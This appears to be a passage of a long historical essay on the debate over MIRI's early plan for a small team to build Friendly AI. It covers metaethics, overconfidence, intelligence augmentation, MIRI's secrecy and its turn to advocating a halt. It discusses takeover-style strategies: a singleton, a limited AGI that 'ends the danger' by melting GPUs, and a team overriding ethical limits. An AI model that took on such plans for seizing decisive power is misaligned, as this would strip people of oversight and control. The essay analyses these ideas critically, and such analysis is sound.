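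One commenter answered that philosophy's record is misleading, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once they solve it. Physics and biology took over questions that once belonged to philosophy. Dai replied with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers, which appears in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. A 2009 survey put thirty important questions to about a thousand professional philosophers, and on the major ones they typically split somewhere between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers granted that today's big questions are bound to be unsettled in any field. He thought a fair test would survey each field once a century from 1611 and measure how far its members came to agree about the old questions, and he predicted that philosophy would do much worse than the sciences.

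That is a prediction, since nobody ran surveys in 1611. Dai's better answer to the commenter was that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could easily check a proposed solution, by a proof or an experiment. The problems in a Friendly AI design do not seem as easy to check. The commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. That is true, but a team about to fix the answers forever needs more than the possibility that the problems are easy.

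Yudkowsky replied that these problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is, and that the true answer should fit on a page once someone has cleared up the confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is a single yes or no, and that most of the difficulty lies in showing that an answer is right. Mathematicians can do that with a proof, but Dai knew of no method in philosophy except to keep looking for flaws and better alternatives, and to become slowly more confident if none turn up.

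Yudkowsky also did not think that other philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances. Those who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures" because they thought so differently from him. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had solved free will the same way he had. He would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at one of the problems Yudkowsky meant to tackle, using the methods Yudkowsky planned to use.

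Dai asked who else counted. He asked about the people who invented utilitarianism or Bayesian decision theory but missed problems that others found later, and about himself, as he had independently reached some of the same ideas about decision theory. Dai added that when they last spoke, Drescher was not convinced of the approach to decisions that Dai and Yudkowsky had both taken, and was still looking for alternatives.

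Yudkowsky was entitled to say that a forecast should draw on people who work as he does, but if only someone who reached his conclusion qualifies, there is no record to learn from, and his confidence rests on his own sense of having got the answer right. Dai did not trust that sense. He recalled that Yudkowsky used to say he had "solved metaethics", and that he was totally dissatisfied with the solution when he read it. Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and believe they were right. Apart from the effect on AGI timelines, he would not have minded if Yudkowsky had merely failed and wasted his donors' money.

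Yudkowsky took the risk of error seriously. At the October meeting he complained that people who proposed Friendly AI designs rarely attacked their own ideas the way cryptographers routinely do. He said that when he was starting out he had found a fatal flaw in each of about ten designs of his own, and that even the one he published in 2001 was "crap". Karnofsky thought that self-criticism was normal in any field that people took seriously, and that it would become normal in this one too. Yudkowsky's self-criticism is to his credit, but he discovered what was wrong with the 2001 design only after he had published it.

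### The hope of a formal answer

Someone asked how anyone could possibly prove a superintelligence safe before turning it on. A commenter replied in November 2012 that vague ideas have sometimes turned out to have simple mathematical cores. Claude Shannon's theory of information provided one for surprise, and Bayesian decision theory provided one for rational choice. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations, provided one for Occam's razor. The commenter suggested that someone might find a similar core for the idea of working out what a machine's designers would have wanted.

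Such a core might be small enough to check. The commenter gave the example of Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Most of Coq consists of complicated methods for finding proofs, which nobody needs to trust because a small central component checks every proof they produce. A Friendly AI might likewise do most of its thinking in ways its makers could not follow, as long as they had verified the part that decides what it is trying to do. The commenter was less hopeful about finding formal answers to the question of what would keep the builders from misusing their power, and referred readers to Dai's post about the team's sanity.

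Dai came across this comment in 2013 and drew the opposite lesson from its examples. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked very good, then turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. If the team's new ideas were of that quality, it still could not be confident that they were final. Muehlhauser mentioned such a flaw at the October meeting. A machine built to use an approximation of Solomonoff induction could never represent certain hypotheses about the world that might be true.

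A formal core lets a team prove that its program matches the mathematics. The proof doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the mathematics captures what people meant by a good outcome, and it can make that question easier to forget.

### Whether a good outcome needs the philosophy

Paul Christiano, a researcher affiliated with the institute who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, questioned the assumption, shared by Dai and Yudkowsky, that a good outcome required solving hard philosophical problems first. He suggested that people could try to build machines that pursue what their owners would want after thinking longer, and that leave the owners in control of later choices. He asked Dai to name one problem that had to be solved before human-level AGI arrived.

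Dai could not name a specific problem, because he thought each design would raise hard problems of its own. Christiano found this unconvincing, because there are usually many ways to achieve a goal, and without a strong reason it is unlikely that all of them run into the same kind of obstacle. Dai offered "thought longer" and "remain in control" as examples. He asked what it means for people to be in control when an AGI will inevitably affect which options they have and what they choose. Christiano answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally.

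Christiano had the stronger argument on this point, because people more or less keep control of companies and armies without an agreed theory of control. But people can correct their mistakes in those cases, and Dai had written his post for Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion to happen too fast for correction.

Dai's objection was different for a slower transition. Each advance in AI would need new safety work, and while careful people did it, others would already be using the new systems. Those others would include people with short horizons and people who thought their own values were simple enough to program in. Even small delays would add up, because anyone can copy an AI, and careful people's share of the future would shrink. Dai thought only a singleton, a single power strong enough to block its rivals, could prevent this.

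Christiano tried to find out exactly where he and Dai differed. He would tentatively support a project that brought forward serious safety work by twice as much as it brought forward AGI, and he would consider ten times as much a clear win. He had once been content with a ratio of 1.1, until Shulman talked him out of it. He thought Dai would reject the trade at any ratio.

### Don't roll your own metaethics

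Dai returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a post aimed mainly at researchers in AI alignment, the field that grew out of work like the institute's. It begins with a story from Dai's internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company. Dai had to try to break a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be unpredictable to anyone without the secret key. An employee in another department had invented it and wanted to use it in a product, against the standard advice to use an established design. Dai had no experience with this kind of code-breaking but quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up.

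Such experiences are so common, Dai writes, that every cryptographer learns how it feels to be confident and wrong, and "don't roll your own crypto" has become part of the culture. Philosophers have no equivalent, because a critic can usually show at most that an idea has a strange consequence, which its author can always accept. Philosophy also has no stock of trusted theories to use instead. Dai had tried many times to talk people out of their philosophical ideas and had almost always failed.

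Metaethics matters here because a design that is safe under one theory can be disastrous under another. Dai argues that if objective moral truths exist, a machine should find and follow them rather than be aligned with human values, but that a machine built to look for them would be disastrous if none exist. Some theories imply that people cannot be mistaken about their values. A designer who assumes this will see no need for the machine to help people think about their values, which would be a grave error if people can be mistaken. Dai suspects that many researchers make such assumptions without noticing.

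One commenter objected that the advice suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who have to invent new codes or there won't be any, and that LessWrong is where people should be inventing metaethical theories. Dai had tried to address this in a footnote, which said that people should keep thinking up theories but not trust them enough to build something important on them until others had reviewed them thoroughly and agreed. Another commenter raised a harder objection, that the advice works in cryptography because good codes already exist, while every well-studied theory in metaethics has known problems. Dai replied that the comparison was about how easily people become overconfident. That is a fair defence of the warning, but it leaves the designer of an AI without an existing theory that is safe to use.

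Someone asked what researchers should do instead. Dai suggested four things:

- Design AI systems that do not depend on contested philosophy, and explain why the outcome would be acceptable under every position that people now plausibly hold.
- Work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, in case someone finds an answer that everyone can accept.
- If both look too hard, say so plainly to company leaders, officials and the public.
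- Support a pause in AI development.

The first suggestion is close to what Christiano had proposed twelve years earlier, but Christiano thought it enough that no one had shown any particular philosophical problem to be an obstacle. Dai wants the designers to go through the rival theories one by one and show that none of them is an obstacle.

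## Dai's alternative and what became of the plan

Dai had proposed an alternative to the institute's plan in his 2011 post on strategy. He argued that the best human researchers are probably smart enough to build an Unfriendly AI but not a Friendly one. If so, he concluded, the world should first produce smarter researchers and try to delay AI until they are ready.

### Cleverer people first

Dai wrote that cloning and embryo selection (choosing among embryos by their genes) were already known ways to produce many more people with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, or an IQ of 180 and above. Other possibilities were drugs or surgery for adults, and uploading people and then improving the uploads. He thought these routes were more likely to succeed than a direct attempt at Friendly AI, and would be less harmful if they failed. Even if the effort ended in disaster, the minds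 in charge would probably have started out human, so the future might keep some human values.

One commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, noting that the species that invented the windmill later built the space shuttle. Dai replied that he was thinking of the next hundred years at most, because over a longer period somebody would probably amplify human intelligence anyway. This turns his minimum level of intelligence into a question of whether people of present ability can finish a Friendly AI before someone finishes an Unfriendly one.

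In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky considered waiting until human intelligence could be augmented, and decided against it. He compared building an AI to building a 747, and enhancing a brain to enlarging a bird to the same size. He argued that if AI is much harder than augmentation, augmented people will arrive first whatever he does, and his work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, anyone who waits for augmented people may wait too long. He saw only a small range of cases in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help. He was not very confident of this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found a way to augment people that was easier and safer than AI.

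Dai answered that one of the harmful cases was quite plausible, the one in which augmentation and UFAI are about equally hard and FAI is much harder than either. In an example with invented dates, the first augmented researchers would start work in 2055, someone would build a UFAI in 2060, and ordinary humans would need until 2090 to build an FAI. If work on FAI draws enough talent from augmentation to delay it by three years, and also brings UFAI forward by three, the UFAI arrives in 2057 and the augmented researchers don't start until 2058. Yudkowsky's warning about waiting also assumes that a team that starts now could finish in time, but if FAI is the hardest of the three, that team would also finish too late.

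Timing is the weak point of Dai's plan too. A child selected as an embryo in 2011 would be about fourteen in late 2026, so embryo selection could have helped only if somebody had also held AI back for decades. Dai's plan included this delay and would have depended mostly on it, but nobody had shown how to achieve it.

The idea had some support at the time. Justin Shovelain, another participant in these debates, circulated a document arguing for amplification first, and most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai left him to make the argument, and it faded. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building FAI discouraged people, though he has no direct evidence. A commenter offered a more mundane explanation. He had recently urged people to fund such work, and they had assumed the institute was already doing it.

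*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) reopened the debate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against Dai in a comment he described as about three quarters honest opinion and one quarter devil's advocacy. He wrote that the world already has geniuses, and that they have done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI. The obvious first guess, in his view, is that more geniuses would speed up everything and humanity would reach the same end sooner.

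Byrnes considered three ways to rescue the plan and found problems with each. The first was that some people may be clever enough to advance dangerous AI but not to see that they shouldn't, and augmented people would be past that stage. In his experience, though, intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seemed largely unrelated. The second was that cleverer executives and politicians might make better decisions. He objected that millions of people are already cleverer than those in charge, and a few thousand more would not change who gets power. He had more sympathy for the third, selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science for that did not exist. He later added that parents would have no particular reason to choose truth-seeking children over ambitious ones.

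In Byrnes's simple model, geniuses do the same work faster, but Dai argues that they would also do work that nobody can do now. If Dai is right about the threshold, augmented researchers would give the world a chance of FAI that it did not have before. They could also help everyone else reach UFAI sooner, so the plan depends on most of them choosing to work on FAI. Dai expected them to, because the danger would be more obvious to smarter people, but he offered no evidence for this. Byrnes's experience counts against it, though that experience is with people in the ordinary range of intelligence and may not apply to people far above it.

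### The confidential years

The institute kept working on the problem with the people it could find. From 2013 it concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should handle logic, decisions and its own place in the world. By 2017 its first goal was no longer a superintelligence that would look after humanity's whole future.

MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good outcome, which it thought would require a long stable period for humanity to work out what kind of future it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the period in which a careless AGI project could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely tool was a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with only the abilities needed for a few scientific and engineering tasks that would remove the danger. It wanted a "strategically adequate project" to build this system, with tight security,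 trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. The developers would have to understand what every part of the system was doing and be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their case for its safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions. The list describes the sort of team that Dai had asked how to get, but not how to recognise one.

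Around the same time, the institute began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern AI systems. It hoped to find a way to build powerful systems that people could understand and direct from the outset. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explained this work and announced that the institute would now keep most of its results private unless someone decided to release them.

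Soares gave two examples of what a discovery about safe AI might resemble. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It guarantees a limit on the error without making any computation faster, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, though it looks just as harmless. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which kind of insight they have found. Those who worried about this held back from whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

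In 2013 Dai had asked Muehlhauser how the institute would get outside mathematicians to stop if the work proved dangerous. The policy partly solved this problem, because outsiders can't continue work they have never seen. But Soares accepted that the institute would get less scientific feedback from outside researchers, and that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. In the illustrative model of a feasibility study, secrecy lowers the fixed harm *c* by preventing leaks, but probably raises the rate of mistaken approvals *f*, because fewer people are looking for errors. Secrecy also made Dai's favoured safeguard, a cryptography-style contest, impossible.

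### The institute changes course

In November 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the new work to end soon. In December 2020, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he reported that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main effort. They gave it up partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought remained before AGI. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the old projects.

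After more than two years of looking for a better research plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023, ahead of research, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction, and MIRI had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time. It thought the new plan was very unlikely to work, but every alternative it knew of seemed even less likely to.

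According to a footnote in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They thought people should instead pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. On this point, the institute's two most senior researchers had come to roughly the view Dai proposed in 2011. When MIRI shared the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter warned that even a very kind person, uploaded and made superintelligent, might destroy everyone by accident over millions of subjective years. Another suggested uploading many people and improving them slowly, so that none gained too much power over the rest.

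One commenter on the update disputed the pessimism about research, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. If the institute's researchers shared a similarly mistaken assumption, their failure is weak evidence about whether other people could succeed.

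MIRI has kept to its new course. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it called for agreements that would stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research, while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. By June 2026, when *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news and analysis channel, MIRI had also published an op-ed in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a global halt. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, which bears on whether a halt could include China.

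### Dai's case against the original plan

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that the old plan was bad even given what people knew in 2013, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. He thought its defenders would now say that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case it was easy.

One of his reasons was the metaethics warning that the institute would have built a superintelligence on new or disputed philosophy. Success would also have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted the group with that power if they had known about it, so the institute would have had to override widely held ethical limits. Dai also thought the plan had predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and had made it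 harder for advocates of a pause to get attention and money.

His remaining reason was a dilemma about what he calls illegible safety problems, hidden traps that a team may fail to notice or make clear to others. A small team could never be justifiably confident that it had found them all, even if there were none. A team cautious enough to see this would never launch its AI, which would make the project pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

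One commenter suggested that a team could try to solve the problem without being overconfident, check its answer three or four times, and use the AI only if the answer held up. Dai replied that such checks mean little in a small team working fast and in secret. Even in cryptography, researchers have published security proofs that others found years later to rest on false assumptions. He wanted thousands of world-class researchers to examine a design over years or decades. The commenter thought this argument proved too much, since experts in cryptography do sometimes know that a system is secure against certain attacks. They agreed that the standard should be extremely high, but probably disagreed about how high it should be for a team in a desperate situation.

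Byrnes had always understood the case for building FAI to be that it was a very bad plan and every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute it. He argued that someone would eventually build superintelligence, and that even a large international project, a "CERN for AI", would rely on doubtful philosophy, miss hidden problems and put a few people within reach of enormous power.

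This weakens the dilemma, because whether a launch is reckless depends on what happens without it. Suppose a team thinks its design has a 40% chance of working, and that rivals have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it holds back. Launching then cuts the risk from 90% to 60%. But the team has to estimate both numbers itself. Dai pointed out that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless, and this bias would make the team rate its own design too highly and its rivals' prospects too low. If the true figures are 20% and 60%, launching raises the risk from 60% to 80%. Byrnes's argument is sound within its limits, but a team can use it safely only if it has the sanity Dai asked about.

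### Whether the institute meant to build it, and who was listening

Another commenter, who had spent several hours a week with the institute's researchers for about ten years, doubted that building a world-changing AI had ever been the institute's main plan. As this commenter understood it, the institute was trying to make technical progress, create a public field of research, and help the people who would make decisions about AGI think more clearly. Dai originally described a plan "to take over the world" but changed the wording after objections.

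Dai explained that he was referring to the institute as it was more than twelve years earlier, and the evidence about that period supports him. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky summed up the institute's founding idea: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. The evidence about later years is less clear. In 2017 MIRI said that it aimed to share its insights with leading developers. A former employee remembered internal discussions of what a limited AI might do to end the danger, such as melting all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI), but found it unclear how far the institute meant to do this itself.

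Byrnes also doubted that the plan to build FAI had drawn in rivals. Dai's evidence was that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that the institute could have given talks and made introductions without trying to build FAI, or the reverse. He guessed that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had never seen the institute as a competitor. Publicity about AI risk may well have sped up AGI, but it also helped create the field of alignment. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more effort into warning people.

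Byrnes is right about the DeepMind examples, but OpenAI is a less clear case. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk about what became OpenAI, Sam Altman reasoned that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning in the video. The resemblance shows how easily another group could reach the same conclusion about itself, though it does not prove that Altman got the idea from the institute.

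### Stopping research and declining to launch

Carl Shulman had predicted that a good small team would be able to stop. The commenter who doubted the building plan also thought this prediction had proved correct, because the institute abandoned its main research programme and changed direction.

This counts against Dai's fear of sunk costs. The institute had spent three years on the programme, and its annual spending had grown from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. Its leaders still ended the programme and said publicly that it had largely failed. Dai credited Yudkowsky with being able to change his mind, which he thought put Yudkowsky ahead of at least 99% of people, but added that Yudkowsky sometimes took years to do so and that the delay did harm.

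The evidence about identity is weaker, because the institute's leaders gave up a theory but kept their cause and their standing within it. When the institute stopped its research, they could keep working against the same danger by publicly criticizing AI, and they became much better known.

The history provides little evidence about overconfidence. Shulman had described a team giving up a design because it could not prove the design safe, but the institute gave up because its progress was too slow, which is easier to notice than a hidden flaw in a design that seems to work. It never had a finished design to approve or reject, so nobody learned how often it would have approved a bad one. Soares's remark in 2018 that nobody expected the research to die soon was too optimistic, but a poor forecast about a speculative project is only slight evidence of how the team would have judged a finished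 design. Dai thought the world had been lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark". He believed that if they had almost worked, the institute would have had a high chance of destroying the world.
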